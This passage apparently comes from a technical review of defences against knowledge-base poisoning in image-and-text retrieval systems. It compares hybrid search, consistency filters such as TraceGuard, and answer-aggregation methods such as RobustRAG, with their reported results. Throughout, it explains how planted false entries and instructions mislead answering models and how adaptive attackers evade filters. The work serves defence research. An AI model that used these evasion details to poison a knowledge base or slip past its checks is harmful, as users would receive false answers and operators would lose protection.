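The combined search also failed to block retrieval on at least one collection. When Thornton repeated the simpler attack on 2,000 Wikipedia articles from a dataset called FEVER, the system retrieved both planted documents in all 25 attacks, with or without the keyword search. Thornton records an overall success rate of zero because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless questions and so failed the stealth requirement. That would help a defender who monitors what the system retrieves, but users would get the planted documents even more often.

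There is also no figure for how the combined search affects answers. Thornton tested whether five language models followed the planted instructions, and between 46.7% and 93.3% of attacks succeeded. However, those tests put the documents straight into the model's input without a search.

Even a simpler kind of poisoned document can easily rank high in both kinds of search. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question that contained the question. They used reciprocal rank fusion to merge the results of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older method that compares texts by their overall vocabulary. At least one planted document reached the top ten for every question in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and for 91.0% of questions in NFCorpus, a medical collection. On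 NFCorpus, the merged search was more exposed than either method alone, at 87.6% for BM25 and 82.4% for latent semantic analysis.

The false texts in *Poisoned-MRAG* also begin with the user's question, so adding a keyword search to an image-and-text system would probably make them easier to retrieve. The approach looks more promising against false entries written without regard to the question's wording.

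### What fusion does to ordinary results

Thornton did not measure whether the combined search finds better or worse documents when there is no attack, and results from other studies are mixed. Cormack and colleagues found that reciprocal rank fusion usually improved on the best single ranking, by 4% to 5% on average. They combined many rankings, 30 in each pilot experiment, all from complete queries.

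*IRPAPERS* reports a similar result with only two kinds of search. Text search put the right page first for 46% of questions and image search for 43%, and combining their scores raised this to 49%. Only text search succeeded on 22 questions, and only image search on 18. A perfect combination would have added those 18 to text search's successes and reached about 56%, so combining the scores achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over text search alone.

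Fusing a strong search with a weak one can make the results worse. Sung and colleagues scored rankings from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant documents came. On SciFact without poisoned entries, BM25 alone scored 0.662, latent semantic analysis alone scored 0.295, and the fusion of the two scored 0.465. Adding latent semantic analysis to BM25 therefore lowered the score by about 30%.

A comparison with image-and-text entries comes from a different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pix2Evidence*. Their knowledge base holds screenshots of Wikipedia pages with transcriptions of the text in them. One version of the system searches a single index in which each embedding covers both the screenshot and its transcription. Another version adds a text-only index and merges the two result lists, and both pass three items to the model. These are percentages of correct answers on five sets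 of questions, with no attack:

| Search | SimpleQA | EVQA | NQ | NQ-Tables | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single joint index | 73.4 | 40.6 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Two lists, reciprocal rank fusion | 63.7 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 |
| Two lists, best rule for each set | 67.3 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 |

The joint index did better than merging separate searches on every set, whichever of the four merging rules was used. On SimpleQA, reciprocal rank fusion also did worse than the text-only index, which reached 66.2%. With room for only three items, one that the weaker search ranks highly can push out one that the model needed.

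Both of those searches used the whole question and differed only in what was indexed. Merging their results with reciprocal rank fusion lowered scores by 0.5 to 10.2 points. On InfoSeek, retrieve-then-merge lowered scores by 35 points, even with twice as many slots for results, because each search used only half of the query.

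## Checking whether an entry's image and text agree

A consistency check compares each entry's image with its text and discards the entry if the two seem to be about different things. Changing the search, by contrast, leaves every false entry in the knowledge base.

The retriever already computes what the check needs. With I′ and T′ again standing for the embeddings of an entry's image and text, each of length one, the measure is their cosine similarity:

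agreement = I′ · T′

The system drops any entry whose image and text agree less than a set threshold. The joint score doesn't compare an entry's image with its text, so a text about bicycles paired with a photograph of a Boeing 707 could still rank well because of the photograph, but the entry would probably fail this check.

The operator has to choose a threshold, and one that suits one encoder and one kind of text may be wrong for another. The operator can instead discard a fixed share of entries, such as the 5% with the lowest agreement, but this removes 5% of the knowledge base even when none of it is poisoned.

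### Before or after the search

A system can check the whole knowledge base before anyone searches, or check only the entries that a search returns. Checking the whole knowledge base takes one calculation per entry, when the entry arrives, while checking only the returned entries takes a few calculations per question.

If the system replaces each removed entry with the next one in the ranking, both ways give the model the same final list, because whether an entry's image and text agree doesn't depend on the question. Without replacement, the model may receive few entries. In the main experiment in *Poisoned-MRAG*, nearly all the entries retrieved for the attacked questions were poisoned, so even a perfect check would have left the model to answer mostly from its training.

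### A fact that the picture cannot show

An attacker could pair a genuine photograph of a 707 with the text "The Boeing 707 is a four-engined jet airliner developed by Norvane", a company that doesn't exist. The photograph shows a four-engined jet airliner but not who developed it, so the false text should agree with the picture about as well as the true text. It might even agree better than a genuine passage about 1950s airline orders from the 707's encyclopedia article, because that passage has little to do with how the aircraft looks.

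An entry's image and text can agree even when the text is false, and the check measures only agreement. A dirty-label entry, which uses the user's own photograph, could therefore pass. On an InfoSeek question such as who developed the 707, its image and text are both about the right aircraft, even if the text names the wrong developer.

The check is more likely to work when the question asks what the picture shows, as in OVEN. *Poisoned-MRAG* describes an attacker who wants a photograph of the White House to produce the answer "Buckingham Palace". A dirty-label entry would pair a photograph of one building with a text about the other, and an encoder like CLIP can probably tell the two buildings apart. Clean-label poison, whose image appears to fit its false text, should usually pass the check. These are only expectations, because the paper's experiments did not include a consistency check.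 They covered the three changes to the search, paraphrasing the question, removing duplicate entries and purifying the entries.

For the invented company, checking the claim itself makes more sense. Liang and colleagues tried a text filter that looked for planted instructions and then checked the text's claims against the web. It often blocked the false texts from two earlier attacks because their false claims were explicit.

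### False texts that fit their images

Edemacu and Shokri measured how well images and captions agree in MM-MEPA, their attack that pairs unaltered images with false captions. For each question, they computed the genuine image's similarity to the genuine caption and to the false one, using four retrievers (CLIP, OpenCLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP). The scores for genuine and false captions overlapped heavily in all four. The attack is designed to pass a consistency check, so it uses only false captions that stay reasonably close to the image.

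They compared the scores without running a filter at any threshold, so there is no removal rate to report. But the more the scores overlap, the less a threshold can separate false captions from genuine ones. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, removing half the false captions would also remove half the genuine ones, which is no better than deleting entries at random.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did run the filter, in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They attacked systems that match a patient's image with stored medical images. In one of their collections, each entry is a chest X-ray with a radiologist's report. Their attack, M3Att, planted 40 entries, less than 1% of the collection. Each had an X-ray altered too faintly to notice, but enough to make it similar to many other X-rays, and a report with a plausible error,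 such as a milder grade of disease or a different disease that looks similar. The attacker did not need to know the questions in advance.

The filter discarded entries with low agreement before the search. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one poisoned entry appeared among the results:

| Results counted | No filter | Consistency filter |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 32.56% | 29.87% |
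| First three | 60.69% | 50.78% |
| First five | 75.87% | 57.89% |

Yang and colleagues describe the retrieval of poison as "largely unchanged". That is fair for the first result but not for the first five, where the filter lowered poison retrieval by 18 points, or about a quarter. It lowered poison retrieval in the first three and first five results more than any of the six other filters they tried. A strict enough threshold would do this in any collection, so whether the filter was worth using depends on how many unpoisoned reports it also discarded, and there is no figure for that.

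The poisoned texts were also hard for people to spot. Two doctoral candidates in medicine tried to pick them out of a pool of 200 texts. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when only 2 were. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were actually poisoned.) Part of the drop occurs because, with only two texts to find, a few false alarms lower the score sharply even if the readers are just as perceptive.

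### An altered picture and a page with no text

Liang and colleagues studied poisoned entries in which the picture contains the false information. For example, an attacker might edit a photograph of a Boeing 707 to show two engines instead of four. The caption, "a Boeing 707 on a runway", is still true of the aircraft, and the picture still looks like a 707.

In one of the systems, another model writes the caption after the picture arrives, so a consistency check would compare the picture with a description of itself. If the captioning model doesn't detect the edit, its caption is general and still matches the picture, and if it does, the caption mentions two engines and matches even better.

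The edits also changed the image embeddings very little. In a sample of 180 pictures, 98.9% of the altered versions had embeddings within a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.2 from the original's. This suggests that an accurate caption would usually still agree with the altered picture, although Liang and colleagues did not test that directly. They did test an image-forgery detector, which blocked 3.89% of the altered pictures, and the text filter, which blocked 22.78% when applied to the generated captions.

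Some knowledge bases store only images, so each entry has an image embedding I′ but no text embedding T′ to compare it with. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked systems that store each page of a document as a screenshot and match the user's question directly with the page images. An operator could extract the words from the screenshot with text-recognition software, but the text extracted from a false page would also be false and would match the image.

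Shereen and colleagues tested another check, in which a second model judges whether the page is relevant to the question, whether the answer is relevant, and whether the page supports the answer. Two of the three judging models caught nearly all the attacks, giving them average scores of 0.03 or less on all three criteria. When the attacker also designed the page to fool one of these two judges, that judge's average scores rose to between 0.79 and 1.00, but the scores from judges the attacker had not targeted barely changed. Keeping the judge's identity secret may therefore help.

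However, the test was probably easy. In the version of the attack aimed at every question, the planted reply was "I will not reply to you!", which is plainly irrelevant to the user's question. By contrast, a page that names the wrong developer of the 707 is relevant and supports the wrong answer, so a judge that checked only these three things would have no basis for rejecting it.

### A plain threshold on training data

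More evidence comes from work on training data, where the attacker plants image-text pairs so that a model learns a false association. An earlier filter dropped pairs with low similarity. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) point out in *Better Safe than Sorry* that the right threshold for this filter varies with the type of attack and is hard to calculate beforehand, and that a poor choice can discard a lot of clean data. Their own method sorts pairs into a safe set and a risky set by similarity. The model still learns from the images and texts of the risky pairs, but separately, so that it does not learn to connect them. An operator of a knowledge base could likewise move doubtful entries down the ranking instead of deleting them, which would do less harm when the doubt was mistaken.

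*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, which tested several filters on 19 attack configurations. On average, a plain filter based on CLIP similarity removed 36.54% of the poisoned pairs and 4.55% of the clean ones.

Almost none of the attacks had a removal rate near that average. The filter removed more than 93% of the poison in six configurations and less than 27% in each of the other thirteen. The mean for those thirteen was 8.4%, only slightly better than deleting 5% of the pairs at random. In one of the six, the attack gave pictures captions from the wrong category, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about a plane, and the filter removed all of the poison. The result for another of the six, an attack called BadCLIP, is doubtful. The filter removed 97.73% of the poison in the main comparison, but in a separate test, a similarity threshold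 that discarded 5% of the clean pairs caught only 2% of the poisoned ones.

This filter is therefore likely to work very well against crude mismatches between image and text, but hardly at all against poisoned entries made more carefully.

### Comparing an entry with its neighbours

A stronger check also compares the entry with others. Suppose someone pairs a photograph of a 707 with a text about the DC-8, which looks similar. The pair may still pass a simple threshold for image-text agreement. But the most similar photographs show other 707s and have texts about the 707, so the DC-8 text stands out among them.

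Li and colleagues built their filter, TraceGuard, around comparisons of this kind. Two of its measures are:

text support = average of T′ · T′ⱼ over the ten entries j whose images are closest to I′

image support = average of I′ · I′ⱼ over the ten entries j whose texts are closest to T′

A low value means that entries with images similar to this one's have different texts, or that entries with similar texts have different images. In an invented example, a genuine text about the 707 might have a text support of 0.80, while the DC-8 text might have 0.60.

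Four more measures check for other signs of poisoning. The first moves from an entry to others with similar images, then from those to entries with similar texts, and compares the results with those reached in the opposite order. The second measures how much closer an entry is to its neighbours in one modality than in the other. The third measures how common the entry's most frequent phrase is in the whole collection, and the fourth tests whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit its neighbours better.

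TraceGuard combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the most suspicious 10%. It then has to decide how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. It tries groups of different sizes, from the top 1% of a ranking to the top 70%, and computes a contrast for each:

contrast = average count inside the group − average count outside it

It chooses the group with the highest size × (contrast − 2) among those with a contrast of at least 1. Finally, it looks for a better group, for example by collecting every pair that contains a phrase common among the suspicious pairs but rare elsewhere.

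Across the 19 configurations, this removed an average of 98.44% of the poisoned pairs and 5.38% of the clean ones. It found at least 90% of the poisoned pairs in every configuration, a great improvement on the plain filter, and removed less than one extra clean pair in a hundred. Clean losses ranged from 0% to 16.17%.

### Why the results may not carry over

All 19 configurations concern training data, and Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to exploit a weakness specific to attacks that poison it. Poisoned pairs have to push a model in the same direction to change what it learns, which tends to leave repeated patterns. A poisoned entry in a knowledge base only has to reach the top few results for one question, so it need not resemble any other poisoned entry.

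When an attacker plants several similar entries, they can raise one another's text support. Five dirty-label entries for one question all contain the same photograph, so four of the ten nearest images to any one of them belong to the attacker. If their texts have a similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.60 with the honest texts nearby, the text support is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74, much closer to the honest value of 0.80 in the invented example. With eleven such entries, all ten neighbours would be poisoned.

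The search for shared phrases might catch these entries, since "developed by Norvane" would appear in five texts and nowhere else, but a phrase counts only if it appears in a large enough share of the suspicious group. In a knowledge base the size of the InfoSeek one, the smallest group that TraceGuard first considers is 1% of the entries, or about 4,800, and five entries are about 0.1% of that group.

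TraceGuard may also miss small amounts of poison. With the attack BadCLIP++, it found none of the poison at any of the four rates tested between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of the collection each time. This seems to conflict with the main comparison, where TraceGuard removed all the BadCLIP++ poison even though the published removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the pairs were poisoned. Success seems to depend on what else is in the collection as well as on the amount of poison.

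Detection also depends on the encoder. With one version of CLIP, the filter found all the BadCLIP++ poison, and with another it found 1%. For a different attack, the same change of encoder raised detection from zero to 99.58%. An operator who does not know which attack to expect has no way to choose between the two encoders.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. The results differed by attack:

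| Attack and change | Poison removed | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.40% | 4.20% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 100% | 87.33% | 9.00% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.07% | 10.20% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.46% | 1.55% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.67% | 33.88% | 16.49% |

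Changing the wording did little to hide BadCLIP++'s poison. Altering the images as well hid nearly all of it, but the attack then hardly worked even without a filter. This fits the theory behind TraceGuard, in which poison has to leave a pattern to be effective. Text-Guided Backdoor fits the theory less well, because two alternative wordings hid most of its poison and the attack remained about as strong as before. Its results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop in detection is too large to ignore.

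Removing most of the poison does not guarantee safety. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. A knowledge base is probably more sensitive to any poison that remains, because a single false entry can change an answer.

The filter is slow but feasible to run. The measured steps took between three and four hours on the largest collection, which has 591,753 pairs. Unlike the plain check, the filter compares each entry with its neighbours, so an operator would have to find the neighbours again as the knowledge base grows.

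### The cost in honest entries

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on collections with no poisoned entries. It removed between 5% and 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed one. The mixed collection had equal numbers of pairs from four sources, but the share removed ranged from 5.73% for one source to 41.42% for another. Clean pairs can look suspicious for ordinary reasons, such as a caption template that one source uses often.

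A knowledge base with very little poison in it is almost the same as one with none. Suppose an attacker adds five poisoned entries for each of 50 questions to the 481,782 entries of the InfoSeek knowledge base, and suppose TraceGuard performs there exactly as it did on average in the 19 configurations. The result would be roughly this:

| Entries | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 481,782 | 26,000 | 456,000 |
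| Poisoned | 250 | 246 | 4 |

The filter would discard about 105 honest entries for each poisoned one. Its error rate on honest entries is quite low, but honest entries outnumber poisoned ones by almost two thousand to one. If one entry in 20 were poisoned, a filter with the same error rates would discard about one honest entry for each poisoned one.

A plain filter with its average rates would discard about 22,000 honest entries to remove 91 poisoned ones. Having people review the discarded entries would not easily solve this in either case, since more than 99 out of every 100 would be honest.

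The person asking a question, though, cares less about how many entries are discarded than whether the right one remains. If the filter removes 5.38% of honest entries without favouring any subject, about one question in 19 loses its entry. Assuming that each question has one useful entry and that the model fails without it, a system that answered 95% of questions correctly would fall to about 90%, or to 76% if the filter removed 20% of honest entries. These are estimates, because none of these experiments measured the clean accuracy of a retrieval system with a consistency check in place. By comparison, the changes to the search lowered clean accuracy on InfoSeek by 35 to 80 points.

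Results from training cannot fill that gap. When Li and colleagues randomly removed as many training pairs as TraceGuard had, clean performance stayed within half a point of the original for two attacks and fell by less than three points for a third. A model can still learn what an airliner looks like after losing many pictures of airliners, but a knowledge base may have only one passage that says who developed a particular aircraft, and removing that passage would remove the answer.

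The losses may also fall most heavily on rare subjects. Li and colleagues note that harmless but unusual examples can receive extreme values on their measures. Suppose the knowledge base has 40 entries on the 707 and one on an obscure prototype. The ten pictures closest to a photograph of a 707 all show 707s, and their texts are similar. The ten closest to the prototype's picture show other aircraft, because there is no second picture of the prototype, and their texts are about those aircraft. The honest text about the prototype might then have a text support of 0.55, lower than the 0.60 of the misplaced text about the DC-8. Any threshold on this measure that caught the misplaced text would also discard the only entry on the prototype.

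A plain check could have a similar bias. If the prototype's name was rare or absent in the encoder's training data, the encoder would have little basis for matching it with the picture, so an accurate entry could score low. The answering model is also less likely to have learned about such an aircraft in training, so users would be more likely to notice the missing entry than on a question about the 707.

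## Comparing separate answers instead of merging the evidence

A text that names the wrong developer can still match its photograph, so a consistency check may leave it in the knowledge base. Isolate-then-aggregate is designed for cases where some poisoned entries reach the answering model, and it limits how much each one can affect the final answer. The system divides the retrieved entries into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

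In the usual design, the model reads all the retrieved entries together, and an entry's influence need not match its share of the list. A poisoned entry can state its claim more directly than the honest ones, repeat it, or discredit the others. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack whose text labels the correct answer as outdated. For example, a text saying that older sources wrongly credit Boeing with the 707 might lead the model to discount four accurate entries beside it. If the model answers from each entry separately, that text has no other entries to discredit and spoils only one of several answers.

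Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tested an attack in which one of ten web passages was false and repeated its claim ten times. The poison share was 0.10, but the attack success rate with the Mistral-7B model was 80% on one set of questions and 37% on another.

### Combining answers by keyword or by probability

RobustRAG, a defence that handles only text, introduced isolate-then-aggregate to RAG in 2024. The system puts neighbouring passages in the ranking into groups of a fixed size. The default size is one, so ten passages make ten groups. The model generates a separate answer from each group, or outputs "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.

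For multiple-choice questions, the system can simply count votes. Free text is harder, because "Boeing" and "Boeing developed it" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so repetition gains the attacker nothing. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold:

threshold = min(α × n, β)

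Here n is the number of groups that gave an answer, and α and β are settings. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

The other version combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each group, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system adds these up across groups. If the highest total beats the second highest by more than a set margin, the system uses that token. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have chosen with no retrieved text. A probability can't exceed 1, so a corrupted group adds at most 1 to any token's total, however persuasive its text is.

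### Five groups, with one and then three corrupted

Suppose the system retrieves five entries about the 707 and answers from each one separately. The honest entries all name Boeing, and the poisoned ones name Norvane, the invented company. Suppose also that the system gives "Boeing" a probability of 0.9 and "Norvane" 0 when it answers from an honest entry, and gives "Norvane" a probability of 1 when it answers from a poisoned one.

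| | One corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Boeing | 4 | 2 |
| Votes for Norvane | 1 | 3 |
| Keywords kept, threshold 2 | Boeing | Boeing, Norvane |
| Total probability of "Boeing" | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Total probability of "Norvane" | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With one corrupted group, all three ways of combining the answers give Boeing. With three corrupted groups, voting and combining probabilities both give Norvane. The keyword version passes both names to the model without any passages, so the result probably depends on what the model learned in training.

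The threshold has to suit the number of groups. With five groups, a threshold of 2 corresponds to α = 0.4. Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers, which gives a threshold of 2 when ten groups answer but 1 when five do. With a threshold of 1, the single false keyword in the first case would have survived.

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that the attacker cannot spoil the answer to a particular question. With voting, no false text can change the result if the honest groups put the winner ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of corrupted groups. With one corrupted group, Boeing leads by 4 among the honest groups, so the result is guaranteed. With three, it leads by only 2, so there is no guarantee. For keywords and probabilities, Xiang and colleagues work out every final answer the attacker could cause and check the worst one. If it is correct, the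 guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system. The calculation needs the correct answer and the unpoisoned passages, so researchers can run it on test questions, but a deployed system can't use it to show users which answers are safe.

The guarantee requires honest passages that contain the answer to outnumber poisoned ones, because honest passages without the answer don't count in the vote. If only one of the four honest entries includes the 707's developer, a single poisoned entry is enough to tie the vote.

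Using Mistral-7B and keywords, Xiang and colleagues could certify 38% of answers on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, when one passage in ten was poisoned. The figure fell to 28% if the attacker could alter an existing passage instead of adding one, because an alteration can destroy the best honest passage, while an addition pushes out only the lowest-ranked one. With five poisoned passages in ten, they could certify none of the answers.

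In the main experiment of *Poisoned-MRAG*, nearly all the retrieved entries were poisoned, so answering from each one separately would have produced mostly planted answers. To outvote the five poisoned entries per question, the system would need at least six unpoisoned entries that each contained the correct answer, and a collection of 100-token passages may have only one.

### The loss when nobody is attacking

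How much RobustRAG reduces answer quality depends heavily on the task. The scores below are for an unpoisoned set of ten passages. The first five rows give the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. In the biography rows, another model graded each text from 0 to 100.

| Model and task | No defence | Keywords | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69.0 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
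| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 61.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA | 65.4 | 56.4 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8 | 54.2 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 78.4 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 76.6 | 59.4 | not tested |

Each question set had 100 questions, so gaps of two or three points on the short questions mean little. The keyword version lost much more on the 50 biographies. Mistral-7B scored 59.4 on them without retrieved passages, so retrieval added 19 points, and the keyword version kept about 5 of those.

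A biography draws on facts scattered across several pages. At the settings used for this task, if every group answered, a keyword had to appear in four of the ten answers to be kept. If only one page gives a person's birthplace, the system discards it just as it would a lone false claim, because it cannot tell the two apart.

Some short questions need several passages too. Suppose a user photographs a 707 and asks who founded the company that developed it. One entry names Boeing as the developer, and another names Boeing's founder. A model given both entries can answer, but it should abstain when given only one. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. Each simpler question would then need its own majority of useful passages.

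Larger groups let the model combine more evidence. With three passages per group, the probability version's seven-point loss on Mistral-7B disappeared. But ten passages then make only four groups, and two corrupted groups are enough for a tie.

With one poisoned passage in ten, the keyword version cut attack success for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy from 16% to 72%. With GPT-3.5, attack success fell from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy stayed at 51.6%, and the defence lowered accuracy by nine points when there was no attack. In tests with Mistral-7B, the defence took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each of its ten calls handles only one passage.

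### Later methods that put the evidence back together

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom also wrote RobustRAG, tried to avoid that loss of information in *ReliabilityRAG*. They say RobustRAG performs poorly when there is no attack and struggles with complex answers. ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each document separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the answering model reads that set together. This could let it answer the question about Boeing's founder, as long as the two documents' separate answers don't appear to conflict.

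If the contradiction checker made no mistakes, this would remove all the poison as long as fewer than half the documents were corrupted. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect checker: if at most one fifth of the documents are corrupted and the checker's error rates are low, the chance of keeping a poisoned document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. With three corrupted groups out of five, the three Norvane entries would form the largest consistent set, and the model would read only those.

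When two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues were considering web search, where attackers find it hard to reach the top results. In image-and-text retrieval, a dirty-label entry often ranks first, so the same rule would probably favour the attacker.

Tan and colleagues avoid the repeated model calls with PRA-RAG, which forms every combination of a fixed number of retrieved texts and represents each combination by its embeddings. It then looks for the combination closest to more than half of the others and gives the model a weighted average of that combination's embeddings. On the MS MARCO dataset, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 1%.

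The method needs more than half of the combinations to be free of poison, so having mostly clean texts may not be enough. Five texts make ten pairs. With one poisoned text, six pairs are clean, but with two, only three are. The guarantee limits how far the average embedding can move, but does not ensure that the answer is correct. Two texts that differ only in whether they name Boeing or Norvane would have similar embeddings, so a small movement might still change the name in the answer.

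### Splitting documents inside the retriever

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) apply the idea during retrieval, before the model answers. They object that RobustRAG needs many good documents, each sufficient by itself, and several model calls for each question. Their defence, RAGPart, divides every document into fragments and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments and runs a search for each combination. Taking five fragments three at a time gives ten combinations, and so ten lists of results. The documents that appear in the most lists go to the answering model, which runs only once.

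RAGPart defends against documents that would not normally match the question but have wording added to make the retriever select them. This wording usually sits in a few fragments, and averaging dilutes it. If two of five fragments are poisoned, nine of the ten combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues show that most combinations stay safe if one poisoned fragment is not enough to get the document retrieved. In tests on two text collections with four retrievers, RAGPart reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents under all four kinds of attack.

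Earlier defences that partition data can prove that a majority vote is safe, but Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that this proof does not extend to retrieval, because it covers a vote on a single decision and a retriever has to fill several places. Suppose ten lists each hold three documents. Two honest documents appear in all ten, and the third place goes to a poisoned document in four lists and to two other honest documents in three lists each. The poisoned document appears in fewer than half the lists but still comes third overall, so the system retrieves it. Retrieving only one document would restore the guarantee but would often miss useful material. A stricter rule that keeps only documents found in every list removed more poison but also lost more of the relevant documents.

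RAGPart cannot stop a false document that is naturally relevant to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document with the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. A text with the false claim that Norvane developed the 707 poses the same problem, because every fragment of it may be about the right aircraft.

### Choosing among answers from memory, text and images

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) uses separate answers in a system with images. In its method, source-aware trust resolution (SATR), the model writes one answer from its own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from the text together with an image. In the most successful version, Field-Selector, a model then reads the text, the image's caption and the three answers. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use. If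 it rates the text as trustworthy, the system normally uses the proposed answer. For any other rating, a fixed rule selects the answer from the model's own knowledge.

They tested SATR on a new benchmark, QIMG-7, with 110 questions such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?" Each question appears with accurate or false text, and with either an accurate image or one of seven kinds of misleading image evidence, such as a false caption or a false statement written across the picture. That makes 16 conditions per question. In the false-text conditions, the five passages had each been rewritten to change at least two facts. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well accurate reference material supported them. These are the averages with GPT-4o mini, where both score columns include accurate and misleading images:

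| Method | Accurate text | False text | Model calls | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 | 1 | $0.08 |
| Text | 0.920 | 0.430 | 1 | $0.15 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 1 | $0.56 |
| Answer most like the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 | 3 | $0.79 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 2 | $0.23 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 4 | $1.14 |

The method that picks the answer most similar to the other two is the closest to isolate-then-aggregate, but it gave no protection. Comparing answers helps only if they rest on separate evidence, and two of this method's three answers came from the same false text, so they tended to agree with each other.

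Compared with using text and image together, Field-Selector scored 2.7 points lower when the text was accurate and 26 points higher when it was false. The gain came mainly from ignoring retrieval when the text looked bad. Field-Selector chose the answer from the model's own knowledge in 98.9% of the false-text cases. TextTrust is simpler. It checks only the text, then answers either from the text or from the model's own knowledge. It had about a fifth of Field-Selector's cost, and its average over the two conditions was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

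TextTrust rejected the false text every time, which suggests that it was unusually easy to spot. The passages had been rewritten one by one with different kinds of error, so they probably contradicted one another, whereas five poisoned entries that all name Norvane would not contradict one another.

Falling back on the model's own knowledge also worked well here because the model knew the subjects well. On InfoSeek, the system Kim and colleagues trained answered only 18.6% of questions correctly without searching. Newer models would do better, but a fallback can't supply facts a model never learned. Sometimes the fallback is unnecessary. In one case, another version of SATR had accurate text about the accounting firm Ernst & Young and an irrelevant image, but it rejected both and gave no useful answer.

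Field-Selector's effect varied with the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the false-text score from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the accurate-text score from 0.845 to 0.611. For Llama 3.2 Vision, it lowered the false-text score from 0.376 to 0.255. Field-Selector can therefore make the system easier to mislead if the model judges evidence badly.

The benchmark is a weak test of poisoned images. Misleading image evidence changed the average score by at most 2.6 points when the text was accurate, most likely because the questions name their subjects. Answering a question about "this aircraft" would depend far more on the picture.

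### Keeping image-search and text-search results apart

A system could answer separately from the results of the photograph search and the question search, then compare the answers, instead of merging the results. Eletter and colleagues did not test this, because their branches share the same retrieved text. What follows is an inference from Liu and colleagues' results on the 20 InfoSeek questions.

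With dirty-label poison, the photograph search led to 17 planted answers and the question search to 8. The two must have overlapped on at least 5 questions and at most 8. The same arithmetic gives the other ranges for a system that answers only when both branches agree:

| Rule | Planted answers, clean-label | Planted answers, dirty-label | Correct answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search | 19 | 20 | 19 |
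| Merge the two lists | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Answer only if both branches agree | 7 to 12 | 5 to 8 | 0 to 3 |

Requiring the two branches to agree would have blocked at least 9 of the 17 dirty-label answers that got through after merging, but it would also have left at most 3 correct answers out of 20 with no attack. The photograph search gave 7 correct answers and the question search 3, so even a rule that always picked the right branch would reach at most 10, compared with 12 for merging. Some questions need an entry from each list, and separate branches never combine them.

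The answer the model gives without searching could serve as a third vote. If that answer rarely matched the planted one, the attacker would still need both searches to produce the planted answer, so the ranges for planted answers would stay about the same. More correct answers would get through, mostly on questions that the model could already answer without a search.

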